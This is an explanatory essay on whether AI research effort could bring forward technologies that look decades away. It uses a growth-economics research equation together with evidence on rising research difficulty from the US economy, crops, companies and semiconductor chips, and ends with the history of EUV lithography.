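# AI-accelerated research and technologies that look decades away: what rising research difficulty implies

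## How rising difficulty changes the time to a distant technology

Forecasts for technologies that look decades away, such as commercial fusion power, usually depend on how fast people expect human researchers to make progress. Artificial intelligence (AI) that can do research would add to the supply of researchers, perhaps many times over, and so might bring these technologies much sooner. But economists have found that in most fields each further step takes more research than the last. A short equation from growth economics combines the two effects to give a first estimate of how much sooner a distant technology would arrive.

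An estimate that a technology is thirty years away depends on the expected research effort as well as on nature. Fusion is the best-known case. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the US Energy Research and Development Administration, then the federal agency in charge of fusion, tied the date of a demonstration reactor to the level of funding. At the lowest level, a steady trickle of basic research, a practical reactor might never come. A moderately expanding programme would produce a reactor in about 2005 for a total of $16.2 billion in 1978 dollars, an aggressive one in 1998 for $15.5 billion, an accelerated one in 1993 for $14.8 billion, and a maximum effort in about 1990 for $20.1 billion. Bringing the date forward from 2005 to 1993 therefore hardly changed the total cost. The planners saw a roughly fixed amount of work that the country could fund slowly or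 quickly. Bringing the date forward again to 1990 cost a good deal more, because the maximum effort paid for more test machines side by side.

The programme did not get the money ERDA's plan called for. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, recounts that Congress wrote the goal into law in 1980, but budgets fell through the 1980s and 1990s, and the United States never built the next major machine in the sequence. Paz-Soldan, in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, also attributes the receding date mostly to thin funding. Both have a stake in fusion (Dean chaired the 1976 planning group and Paz-Soldan directs a fusion research centre), and because nobody ran the faster programmes, we don't know whether the physics problems would have been solved by ERDA's dates. Even so, a date that depends on effort, as ERDA's did, is the right kind to start from.

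### Effort, productivity and difficulty

Comparing research effort across fields and decades requires a common measure. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) divided yearly spending on research and development by the wage of a skilled worker. The result, S, is the number of researchers the budget could pay for if all of it went to salaries. A laboratory that spends $100 million in a year when skilled workers earn $100,000 has an effort of 1,000 researchers, even if half the money went to microscopes. Dividing by the wage matters because wages rise with the rest of the economy, so a budget can grow for decades without paying for more researchers.

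The technology level, A, measures how far a field or an economy has advanced. It could be transistors per chip, bushels per acre or, for a whole economy, total factor productivity (TFP), which is the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. Research productivity is the percentage growth in A divided by S. If 1,000 researchers raise crop yields by 2% a year, and a generation later it takes 2,000 to do the same, research productivity has halved.

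In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy illustrates an objection to measuring research productivity by percentage growth. A cook who invents one recipe a year adds 10% to a stock of ten recipes but only 1% to a stock of a hundred. Measured productivity falls by 90%, even though a new recipe is no harder to invent than before. Clancy gives two replies. First, researchers' tools improve as the economy grows, so the same number of researchers should add more each year, and the growth models that Bloom and colleagues tested already allow for this. Second, people are used to percentage growth and plan around it.

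Rising difficulty, β, is how fast research productivity falls as the technology level rises. If β is 0, productivity doesn't fall, and a fixed staff produces the same percentage growth forever, as many growth models once assumed. If β is 1, every doubling of the technology level halves research productivity, so a fixed staff adds a fixed amount each year. If β is 2, every doubling cuts research productivity to a quarter, so the amount a fixed staff adds each year shrinks.

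Doing more research at once causes a separate loss. Two thousand people working on a problem in the same year will not find twice what 1,000 would have found, because some of them repeat each other's work or race for the same patent. The duplication penalty, λ, is an exponent on research effort that accounts for this. A λ of 1 means no loss, and a λ of 0.75 means that tenfold effort counts as 5.6-fold. Economists have not settled its value. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in an earlier draft of the same paper, used 1 as their benchmark and 0.75 as a check, partly because their measure of effort already gives less weight to less able, lower-paid recruits. They also pointed out that a sudden doubling of research would probably suffer more from duplication than a gradual one, which is a reason for caution about any abrupt surge of AI researchers. ERDA's maximum effort would have cost about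 2.7 times as much per year as its slowest dated programme and taken a little under half as long, which implies a λ of nearly 0.8, though that is a planner's guess and not a measurement.

Put together, these make the research equation:

growth of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Growth here is the yearly percentage increase in the technology level, and α is a constant that converts researchers into growth. The economist Charles Jones introduced this form in 1995, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) begins its models of AI research with it.

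The equation explains why research effort can climb year after year while technology advances at a steady pace. When S grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ times that rate, divided by β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which forecasts a century of progress in a decade, assumes effort growth of 4% a year, a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for the whole economy, which gives TFP growth of 1.25% a year. This is growth on the default path, the course technology would take if research effort kept growing at its past rate, without AI researchers. A technology is thirty years away if it would arrive after thirty years on this path.

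### From effort to an arrival date

To turn the equation into a date, multiply both sides by A^β and add up over time. One side then depends only on the technology level now and the level at which the technology becomes possible. The other is α times the sum over time of S^λ, which can be called accumulated effort. The technology arrives when accumulated effort reaches a fixed total, and within the equation it makes no difference whether researchers put that effort in over three years or thirty. (It makes no difference either how anyone chooses to measure A. Counting recipes in another way would change β, but not the amount of research between the cook and the hundredth recipe.)

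In the simplest case, each year's worth of progress takes the same amount of effort. Thirty years' worth then requires 30 times today's annual effort, and a tenfold increase in effort delivers it in 3 years. The same calculation applies when a forecaster says "thirty years" and expects flat budgets, even if the steps are getting harder, because the forecast already accounts for the extra difficulty.

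Most fields have not had flat budgets. On the default path, research effort grows by 4% a year and progress keeps a steady pace, so each year's worth of progress takes 4% more effort than the last. With continuous compounding and no duplication penalty, thirty years' worth takes 58 times today's annual effort, nearly double the flat case. If AI raises effort tenfold overnight and effort then keeps growing at 4% a year, the thirty-year technology arrives in 5.2 years. With λ at 0.75, the tenfold rise counts for only 5.6-fold and the wait is 7.7 years. Either way, the technology comes more than two decades early. Rising difficulty accounts for a little over two years of each wait, since the flat case would take 3 years without the duplication penalty and 5.3 years with it.

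β does not appear in that calculation, but it determines how many years of default progress lie between today and a given technology. If research effort grows equally fast in two fields, technology advances more slowly along the default path in the field with the higher β, but the effort needed for each further year's worth of default progress grows at the same rate in both. A forecast date already accounts for β, while someone who starts from a physical target, such as a crop that yields twice as much, still needs β to work out how far off it is.

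If each year's worth of progress took the same effort, a hundred years' worth would take 100 times today's annual effort, and tenfold effort would deliver it in 10 years. If the effort required rises by 4% with each year's worth, the total is 1,340 times today's annual effort, and the hundredth year's worth alone takes about 54 times. Tenfold effort that also keeps growing at its usual rate would then take 46 years. A λ of 0.75 lengthens that only to 49.

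### Why a one-off rise is not enough for distant goals

The two results differ because human research effort, growing at 4% a year, would rise tenfold by itself in about 58 years. An overnight tenfold rise therefore skips about 58 years of that growth and cannot bring any technology forward by more than that. A one-off m-fold rise brings a technology forward by at most ln(m)/0.04 years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The actual saving is always less, because the research that would have been done in the skipped years still needs doing. This shortfall is small for distant technologies and large for near ones. A tenfold rise saves about 54 years on a technology a hundred years away and about 25 years on one thirty years away. The duplication penalty does not change the limit, because it weakens the jump and the growth in effort that the jump replaces by the same proportion.

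The table gives the years to arrival for one-off rises of different sizes, with no duplication penalty and the usual 4% growth continuing afterwards.

| One-off rise in research effort | Technology 30 years away | 100 years away | 200 years away | Most years the rise can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.2 | 46 | 143 | 58 |
| 100-fold | 0.6 | 11 | 86 | 115 |
| 1,000-fold | under 0.1 | 1.3 | 35 | 173 |

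Each further tenfold rise adds another 58 years to the limit, which is more than enough for a technology thirty years off but makes little difference for one five hundred years off.

When research effort jumps tenfold, technology at first advances at ten times the default rate. As researchers complete the easier steps, the pace falls to 3.8 times the default rate after five years and 2.5 times after ten. It keeps falling towards the default rate, even though there are still ten times as many researchers as there would otherwise have been. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the related point that, in a model of this kind, a fixed population of automated researchers cannot sustain exponential growth, just as a fixed population of people could not.

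Sustaining the faster pace requires research effort to keep growing, and at a higher rate than before. For progress to run at ten times the default rate for a decade, research effort would have to jump tenfold and then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. By the end of the decade, effort would be nearly 550 times today's level, and a hundred years' worth of progress would be complete. So for goals a century off, the size of the first jump matters much less than how fast AI research effort grows afterward. This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse spend so much of their argument on how long growth in computing power and AI software efficiency can last.

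The 4% is only a rough guide, because it is a rounded figure for annual growth in US research effort since 1930, and individual fields differ. A tenfold rise can save at most 33 years in a field where effort has been growing by 7% a year, and at most 115 years where it has been growing by 2%. A field whose human research effort has been growing quickly therefore has less to gain from a one-off increase in AI researchers. Human researchers alone also can't sustain 4% growth forever. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that population growth eventually limits their number, and it is now about 1% a year and falling. If growth in human research effort slowed, technologies that look thirty years away would be further off without AI, and AI would save more years than the table shows.

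### What the equation leaves out

In the table, a hundred times the effort delivers a technology now thirty years away in about seven months. That figure should raise doubts, because nobody could build and test a fusion power station that quickly.

One problem is that S combines thinking with everything else a research budget buys. AI researchers add thinking, but they do not by themselves add wind tunnels, reactors, greenhouses or patients. In one version of their model, MacAskill and Moorhouse separate the two, using US figures in which labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. A tenfold increase in thinking, with no additional equipment or physical labour, then counts as a fivefold increase in research effort, before any duplication penalty. Even this may overstate what AI researchers contribute, because the formula lets thinking substitute for equipment without limit, whereas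 a chemist cannot make up for missing reagents by thinking more.

Projects also need serial time, which they spend waiting for one step to finish before the next can start. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, even if a hundred such trials run side by side. ERDA's 1976 plan also included serial time. In its aggressive programme, work on a large test reactor would run from 1979 to 1985, work on an experimental power reactor from 1985 to 1991, and work on the demonstration plant from 1991 to 1998, with each stage starting as the previous machine came into operation. The maximum-effort programme overlapped the stages, took more risk and assumed that every reasonable request for money and staff would be met at once, but the planners still could not bring the date forward beyond about 1990, fourteen years ahead. The research equation has no such minimum.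 A more realistic estimate would subtract the serial time, apply the extra effort to what remains, and then add the serial time back. If ten of the thirty years were serial time, the technology would still take at least ten years, however much effort was added.

How much of the thirty years is waiting is disputed and varies by field. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that slow experiments and scarce equipment would hold progress back, but they expect AI researchers to design far better experiments, replace some with simulations and get more out of old data. They also distinguish a delay at the start from a slower pace throughout. If AI research took a few years to produce results, the acceleration would come later but would still happen. That is a fair point about the average across the whole economy, but it helps less with a particular drug or reactor, whose own tests have to finish before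 anyone can use it.

Finally, the equation assumes that every technology level can be reached with enough research. That is reasonable for an index such as crop yield over the next few decades, but much less so for a specific invention. "Thirty years away" is sometimes an estimate of the work remaining, but people sometimes say it when nobody knows how to make the invention, or whether it can be made. If it is impossible, extra research can only shorten the time it takes to find that out. ERDA's planners allowed for this kind of result. They scheduled a review of the leading reactor design for 1979, and if the physics results were "poor", the plan called for another review in 1982 instead of a new machine.

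## The US economy and its crops: more research for the same growth

Research effort in the United States has grown by about 4% a year since the 1930s, but technology has not advanced any faster. Many growth models assume constant research productivity, which implies that more researchers should produce faster growth. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that this had not happened. Defenders of the models answered that the economy also makes more products than it used to. If the extra researchers were spread across the extra products, each product might have no more researchers than before, and research productivity for each could still be constant. Bloom and colleagues wrote their paper to settle this dispute.

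To test that answer, the economists needed figures for single products, such as corn. They also needed figures for the whole economy to cover the opposite case, where every existing product runs out of improvements but inventors keep adding new products.

### Seventy years of US growth

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measured research output as the growth of TFP in each decade. They measured research effort by dividing national spending on "intellectual property products" by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. That spending is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. This measure of effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth fell by a little under half. Research productivity, or TFP growth per unit of effort, therefore fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years.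 It did rise in the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered by proportionally more than research effort rose.

β is the yearly fall in research productivity (5.1%) divided by the yearly growth in TFP (about 1.6%). It is 3.1 in the published paper and was 3.4 in the 2017 draft. With a β of 3.1, each time TFP doubles, the same percentage growth takes about 8.6 times as much research. At its average pace since the 1930s, US TFP doubles in a little over forty years.

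The β estimate of 3.1 depends on some choices, including which wage is used. Far more people go to college now than in 1930, so the average graduate may be less able than before, and graduate pay may understate how much the wage for a researcher of a given ability has risen. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) repeats the calculation with a wage that grows one percentage point faster each year, and again with output per person in place of wages. β was 2.5 and 2.6, which means that each doubling of TFP multiplies the research needed for the same growth by about six. The duplication penalty matters about as much. If λ is 0.75, crowding explains part of the fall in research productivity and rising difficulty explains less of it, so β drops to about 2.5, close to the 2.4 that MacAskill and Moorhouse pair with the same λ.

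Other ways of counting researchers give much the same result. The number of full-time researchers in the United States rose almost exactly in line with the spending measure. American firms also use ideas from abroad, and the number of researchers across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose 3.4-fold after 1981.

### Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat

Crops make good test cases because, as Clancy points out, an ear of corn, unlike a telephone, is much the same product as it was fifty years ago. US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. Bloom and colleagues compared this growth with public and private research spending on each crop. Their narrow measure of research counts only work on improving seeds through cross-breeding and genetic modification. Their broader measure adds research on crop protection, such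 as herbicides and pesticides.

| Crop and research counted, 1969–2009 | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, seeds only | 23-fold | fell 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 5.3-fold | fell 12-fold | 4.5 |
| Soybeans, seeds only | 23-fold | fell 19-fold | 6.3 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 7.3-fold | fell 5.8-fold | 3.8 |
| Cotton, seeds only | 11-fold | fell 3.8-fold | 2.5 |
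| Cotton, with crop protection | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold | −0.9 |
| Wheat, seeds only | 6.1-fold | fell 12-fold | 6.8 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 2.0-fold | fell 3.8-fold | 3.7 |

The broader measure is the better guide, because a farmer's yield depends on weeds and insects as well as on seed. On that measure, β is around 4 for three of the crops, higher than for the economy as a whole, but research productivity for cotton improved. The table implies that cotton yields were growing nearly three times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, while growth in corn and wheat yields had roughly halved. A slow start may explain part of cotton's improvement, since yields also depend on weather, pests and farmers' decisions.

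The spending figures are also rough. Bloom and colleagues had no direct data on how much private crop-protection spending went to each crop, so they averaged three indirect indicators and filled in missing years by drawing straight lines between the known ones. The cotton result depends on this weaker series. I would therefore not rely on any single row of the table, though seven of the eight show a change in the same direction.

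If a crop's yield now grows by 1.5% a year and there is no duplication penalty, a β of 4 means that doubling the yield takes a total of 250 years of research at today's level of effort. If effort grows by 4% a year, the yield doubles in 60 years. If AI immediately raised effort tenfold and the 4% growth continued, the yield would double in 17 years, provided that breeding and testing the new varieties did not take more growing seasons than that.

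However, yields understate what breeders have achieved if research has shifted towards other goals. Clancy notes that an insect-resistant crop may save a farmer money on pesticide without producing more grain, and that research on drought tolerance has no visible effect in a wet year. But for research productivity in corn to have stayed constant, the share of research that raises yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95%, and Clancy doubts that it fell nearly that far.

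The figures for farming as a whole suggest that crop yields exaggerate how quickly research is getting harder. Using the faster-growing wage, Bloom and colleagues put β for US agriculture at 1.6 if they counted only American research and 2.7 if they counted the world's. With the same wage, β for corn is 3.8 or 6.4. Farm TFP includes savings on labour, machinery and chemicals, whereas yields measure only output per acre. By Clancy's figures, Iowa's corn yield per acre more than doubled between 1963 and 2020 because farmers planted more than twice as many plants on each acre, while the grain per plant stayed about the same.

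### Companies

A few crops might be unusual, so Bloom and colleagues also examined American companies listed on the stock market. No single measure of technology applies to every company, so they used growth in sales, market value, employment and sales per worker. They averaged each over a decade and excluded decades of decline, since innovation does not make a company shrink.

Measured by sales, research productivity fell 3.9-fold among 1,712 companies observed over two decades, 9.2-fold among 469 observed over three, and 40-fold among 149 observed over four. These figures exclude slow-growing and shrinking companies. When the economists included them, counting any growth below 1% as 1%, the three-decade fall was still 7.9-fold. About a fifth of the companies in the two-decade group became more productive at research.

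β for company sales is only 1.1 even though research productivity fell twice as fast as in the whole economy. The reason is that β measures the fall per unit of progress and not per year, and these companies' sales grew quickly. Computer chips are the extreme case, with an 18-fold fall in research productivity and a β of just 0.2.

This is the weakest of the three sets of results. Companies observed for thirty years also get older, and most companies grow more slowly as they mature, whatever happens to science. Clancy calls the measures crude and would not find them convincing without the other evidence. But he reports that Boeing and Hünermund repeated the exercise in 2020 and found similar results for Germany and a steeper decline for China. In 2019, Miyagawa and Ishikawa found rises in some Japanese manufacturing industries and falls in others, with an overall decline too small to distinguish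 from chance.

### Constant amounts or constant percentages

The most thorough criticism of the paper comes from Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They plotted the paper's data and found that US TFP since 1950 follows a straight line, as do crop yields, with about the same amount added each year. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in 2022 that productivity generally grows this way. A fixed yearly addition is a shrinking percentage of a growing total, so research productivity appears to fall when growth is measured in percentages. The choice of measure can even reverse a result. Guzey and colleagues calculate that chip researchers became 18 times less productive if each idea adds a percentage to the number of transistors, but 64,000 times more productive if each idea adds a fixed number.

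In a reply that Guzey and colleagues published with their essay, Bloom and his co-authors accept that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentage growth because rising living standards have depended on it. They add that if even linear growth takes exponentially rising research, exponential growth must be harder still.

US TFP rose about 3.3-fold over the period, so research productivity fell about 12-fold when measured by the amount of TFP added each year, compared with 41-fold when measured by percentage growth. For corn, with crop protection included, the fall is about 7-fold instead of 12-fold. Measuring growth additively, as Philippon does, accounts for 1 of the 3.1 points of β, leaving 2.1. Additive growth describes the output well, but it doesn't explain why that output has taken so many more researchers.

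### Whether TFP measures invention

Guzey and colleagues also object to TFP as a measure of technology. US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy at birth by 2.6 years. Italian TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although income per person had doubled. Recessions and badly allocated capital can change TFP without a change in technology. TFP also barely counts free products. Wikipedia, for example, adds almost nothing to measured output, and measured output fell when Wikipedia put the printed *Encyclopaedia Britannica* out of business.

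These are good reasons not to treat TFP from a single decade or country as a record of invention, but they do much less to explain a 41-fold fall in research productivity over seventy years. If research productivity had stayed constant, true TFP growth would have reached tens of per cent a year by the 2000s, and the unmeasured value of free websites cannot account for that much growth.

If true growth had always been twice the measured rate, β would be about 1.5 instead of 3.1. The lower β would change estimates of how far off a physical target is, but would hardly affect estimates that start from a forecast date.

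### Old fields and new ones

Guzey and colleagues think the case studies could never have answered the larger question, because any single line of improvement eventually slows and growth continues when people open new ones. Nicholas Bloom made much the same point in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, saying that the real question is whether enough new fields appear to offset the slowdown in old ones. He relies on the aggregate figures to answer it. These include new fields, but they also have all the faults of TFP.

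In their draft, Bloom and colleagues admit that this answer could fail if all the additional research went into improving existing products, while a constant number of people kept inventing new ones at a constant rate. They think this is unlikely because they see no reason for the amount of research on new products to stay constant as the population grows.

Still, most technologies that look decades away belong to young fields, so a mature crop may be a poor guide to them. Research can get easier before it gets harder. For example, years of life saved per cancer trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell.

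Nintil, a blog on science and progress, recalculated the chip results with other companies, and with consumer prices in place of wages, and found a decline in research productivity each time. Guzey and colleagues list four adjustments that together could reverse that finding, though they say they don't believe chip research stayed equally productive. Nintil's author doubts the explanation for the decline, seeing no obvious reason why projects should get harder faster than tools get better. A particle collider is a harder project than Marie Curie's laboratory, but its builders also have computers and better materials.

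### More patents, but not more growth

Bloom and colleagues combined two steps, producing ideas and using those ideas to raise output. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) challenge their work by examining each step separately. They linked US patents to Census records of every private American employer from 1977 to 2021.

Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose. So did heavily cited patents and "breakthrough" patents per dollar, which is some evidence that the rise isn't just companies patenting trivial inventions. Among listed companies, the sample that Bloom and colleagues used, the count of all patents per dollar fell. But that sample has become less representative. Listed companies' share of patents dropped from 63% to 55%, and manufacturers' share of breakthroughs dropped from 73% to 12% as software and service companies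 replaced them.

Companies whose patent holdings grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship did not weaken over time. Growth unrelated to a company's own patents declined, particularly after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may be benefiting less from one another's ideas, and they also list regulation and market structure among the things that could hold growth back.

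Patents cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and the ideas that matter most for growth may not be patented. In their results, a 1% increase in a company's research spending was associated with about 0.26% more patents in the late 1970s and about 0.48% more by the 2010s. At the later rate, doubling the spending is associated with about 40% more patents. These estimates are correlations, but they are consistent with diminishing returns to research within a company.

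If Fort and colleagues are right, β overstates how hard inventing has become and obscures a second difficulty, which is turning inventions into growth. Research done by AI could then produce the first working version of a device sooner than a β of 3.1 implies, but the economy might still take at least as long as before to use it.

### Why research gets harder, and whether AI would escape it

β combines several causes, and they would not all affect AI researchers equally.

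The simplest reason research gets harder is that people find the easy ideas first. The difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so AI researchers would face all of it. They would also face it sooner, because faster research reaches the harder problems earlier. Better tools can offset it, as Nintil argues, but judging by the record of total factor productivity, they have not done so completely.

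Another cause is the time people need to learn what others already know. In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors were getting older before their first patent and that research teams were getting larger. Every human researcher has to learn from scratch, but a developer can train an AI model on the scientific literature once and then run as many copies as the available computers allow. This cause should therefore matter much less for AI, except where research depends on practical skills that people in a laboratory have never written down.

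The expansion of research may also have drawn in less able people. According to Fort and colleagues' summary, Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2024 that research productivity falls temporarily as more workers move from production into research, presumably until the share of people in research stops rising. Dividing spending by wages should already correct for some of this, but Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay differs enough between researchers. They cite a long-running study of mathematically gifted young people, in which those in the top 0.25% by ability were about six times as likely to obtain a patent as those who only just made the top 1%. AI would avoid this problem because the millionth copy of a model is as able as the first. But the copies would also tackle problems in similar ways, so without some way of dividing up the work, they might repeat one another more than a million different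 people would, which would show up as a larger duplication penalty.

Companies also do research to protect themselves from competitors, which can use up a large budget without advancing the field. Bloom and colleagues mention this defensive research as a possible alternative to their own explanation. Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) presents a study of American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 that points in a similar direction. The returns to research rose sharply, but rivalry also rose, and companies' research became obsolete faster. Cheaper researchers would not end this rivalry, and companies might all use AI to keep competing in the same way. The rivalry should matter less to a project with a physical goal, such as a working fusion reactor, than to a company defending its market share.

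Of the possible reasons ideas have become harder to find, scarce equipment would be the worst for AI-accelerated research. Fort and colleagues cite recent work by Growiec and co-authors, and by Ekerdt, in which research requires both researchers and laboratory equipment, and a relative shortage of equipment makes ideas harder to find. If that accounts for much of the past decline in research productivity, then adding AI researchers without adding laboratories would worsen the shortage, and equipment would limit research.

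No one can yet reliably say how much each of these causes contributes to β. A value of 3.1 could be too high for AI researchers if education and talent explain much of it, or too low if equipment does.

### What slow growth in effort cannot settle

The research effort behind these estimates grew slowly. Even research on soybean seeds, one of the fastest-growing cases, took forty years to expand 23-fold. When effort grows this steadily, it is very hard to tell whether each step is getting harder or researchers are getting in one another's way, because either would make research productivity fall year after year. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.1 fits the American record about as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.8.

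The two pairs of values imply nearly the same default path but very different responses to a sudden rise in research effort. If effort rose a hundredfold overnight, technology would at first advance 100 times as fast under the first pair and 10 times as fast under the second. It is impossible to tell from seventy years of gradual growth which pair is closer to the truth. Better evidence would have to come from crash programmes, in which a government or industry multiplied its research effort within a few years.

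## Transistor density: each chip generation costs more to develop

Chip companies expanded their research over decades, so we can't use their record to determine how a field responds to a sudden rise in effort either. But it does show that a field with a low β can improve a great deal. Chips have improved much faster than crops or the economy as a whole, even though each improvement took more research than the last.

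A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying transistors, which are microscopic switches that alternate between a one and a zero (Hacker, *How ASML took over the world*). More transistors give a chip more logic and memory. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or 35% growth a year with continuous compounding. Each doubling is a target that companies organise their research around, rather than the result of a law of nature.

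Chipmakers advance in generations of manufacturing technology called nodes. A node's name, such as "3 nanometres", once referred to a measurable length on the chip but is now only a label. Neighbouring transistors in a 3-nanometre process sit roughly 50 nanometres apart. Bloom and his co-authors counted transistors instead of nodes, so their measure does not depend on these labels.

### Eighteen times the effort for the same growth

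Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment, then dividing by the wage of skilled workers. Effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors per chip kept growing by about 35% a year. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years. The economists assumed that growth was steady. If Moore's law slowed towards the end of this period, as some engineers argue, productivity fell further.

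The size of the rise depends on whose research is counted. The table gives the paper's alternatives, with the β each implies and the research effort that another thirty years of Moore's law would take if the trend continued.

| Research counted, 1971–2014 | Rise in effort | β | Extra effort for each doubling | Thirty more years, in multiples of current annual effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 0.19 | 15% | 98 |
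| Narrow | 8-fold | 0.14 | 10% | 67 |
| Narrow, with less weight on conglomerates and memory makers | 11-fold | 0.16 | 12% | 78 |
| Broad, with less weight on conglomerates and memory makers | 26-fold | 0.22 | 16% | 115 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 0.39 | 31% | 428 |
| Intel and AMD | 352-fold | 0.39 | 31% | 428 |

The narrow measures count each company's research spending in proportion to the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. For Intel, that share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. The broad measure counts all research spending by specialised chip companies and applies the patent share only to conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung.

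The 347-fold rise in Intel's research effort mostly reflects its growth from a small company into a large one. In 1971 Intel was three years old and accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research. Nintil cites Intel's extreme figures when asking whether some companies simply got worse at research, but the first four rows are a better guide, and they agree fairly well. The economists may also have missed some early research by companies that later disappeared, in which case effort rose by less than they calculated. They tried to avoid this by including former leaders such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor.

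### Falling productivity and a low β

β is low for chips for the same reason as for company sales, which is that progress was fast. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while density grew by 35% a year, and 6.8 divided by 35 is about 0.2, the lowest value in any case where Bloom and colleagues found a decline. Each doubling took about 15% more effort than the one before, and 21 or 22 doublings in a row multiplied the effort 18-fold.

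Research productivity for corn, with crop protection included, fell by 6.2% a year, almost as fast as for chips. But corn yields take about fifty years to double at the average pace of those years, while chipmakers doubled density about 25 times in fifty years. A doubling of corn yields therefore multiplied the research needed for further growth by more than twenty.

Productivity in chip research fell quickly because research effort rose quickly to meet demand for better chips from many industries. Bloom and colleagues suggest that this demand was growing fast enough to make the extra research worth paying for. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether the result should surprise anyone. After fifty years of doubling, a chip has about 32 million times as many transistors as it did at the start, and there was never much reason to expect the next doubling to take the same number of researchers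 as the first. This is a fair criticism of growth models that assume constant research productivity, but it doesn't change the estimate of β.

At the main estimate, thirty more years of Moore's law would take a total of 98 times the current annual research effort, compared with 30 times if doublings stopped getting harder. If AI raised effort tenfold overnight and effort then kept growing by 6.8% a year, the research equation gives 7.5 years for that progress, or 9.7 years with a penalty for duplicated work (λ = 0.75). Without the penalty, density would at first double every ten weeks, far faster than chip factories could keep up with.

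### Factories, machines and designs

Measures of research effort leave out most of the cost of a new node. A chipmaker also has to build and equip a factory, or fab, and its customers have to design chips for the new process.

A fab for the newest node now costs $20 billion or more, compared with a few billion in the early 2000s. Lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, account for a growing share of that cost. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that in 2001 suppliers quoted $15 million to $20 million for an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine they had not yet built. The first one shipped to a chipmaker in 2010 at a cost of $120 million, and by 2023 the reported price was $350 million.

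Design costs have also climbed. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimates that designing a complex chip costs about $50 million at the 28-nanometre node and about $540 million at 5 nanometres, a rise of around 60% per node. These widely quoted estimates assume a large and mostly new design, and many companies spend much less by reusing blocks from earlier designs. Chip companies report design work as research, so Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort already includes some of it. The fabs and the machines are a separate expense.

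Few companies can still pay for all this. More than twenty could make the most advanced logic chips in the early 2000s, and now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel compete at the newest nodes. The same happened among their suppliers. Nikon and Canon led global lithography sales in the mid-1990s, but Canon gave up on EUV by 2009 and Nikon in 2011, which left the Dutch company ASML as the only supplier of EUV machines. AI could make research cheaper and design faster without reducing the price of a fab. Faster progress might even make fabs harder to afford, because each one would have less time to earn back its cost before the next node replaced it.

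### Forty years to a new kind of light

EUV lithography is an example of a technology that was decades away and then arrived. Lithography works much like developing a photograph. Light passes through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals, and a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. In *How ASML Got EUV*, Potter (2025) credits advances in lithography with a large part of Moore's law.

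EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 436 for the mercury lamps in use when ASML started in 1984. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine must work in a vacuum and use extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses. A laser makes the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin every second.

Developing the ideas took about a decade. American researchers began experimenting with this kind of light in 1981, and Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT started applying it to chips in 1984. When Kinoshita presented an image in 1986, the audience doubted that anyone could have made it. The same year, reviewers for the US government rejected a proposal from Bell Laboratories, saying that nobody would ever need features as small as 0.1 micrometres. Skepticism therefore accounted for part of that decade. By the early 1990s, Bell Laboratories and Sandia National Laboratories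 had demonstrated a working system with a laser-driven light source, and in 1992 Intel approved $200 million for research.

Turning the demonstration into a machine took about seventeen more years. A consortium led by Intel paid for more than a hundred researchers at US national laboratories and aimed to have a system ready for a fab in 2004. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and researchers in New York State used one to make the first full test chips in 2008. According to VerWey, light sources in the mid-2000s were still too weak and wore out, masks had defects, and the mirrors did not last. In 2005, a keynote speaker at one conference predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV.

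Some of those years were avoidable. The US Department of Energy cut its EUV funding in the 1990s, chip sales fell by 32% after the dot-com crash, and engineers found ways to use the older deep-ultraviolet machines well past their expected limit. Those machines can make a 7-nanometre chip, though it takes 34 lithography steps instead of the nine needed with EUV, so finishing EUV was less urgent.

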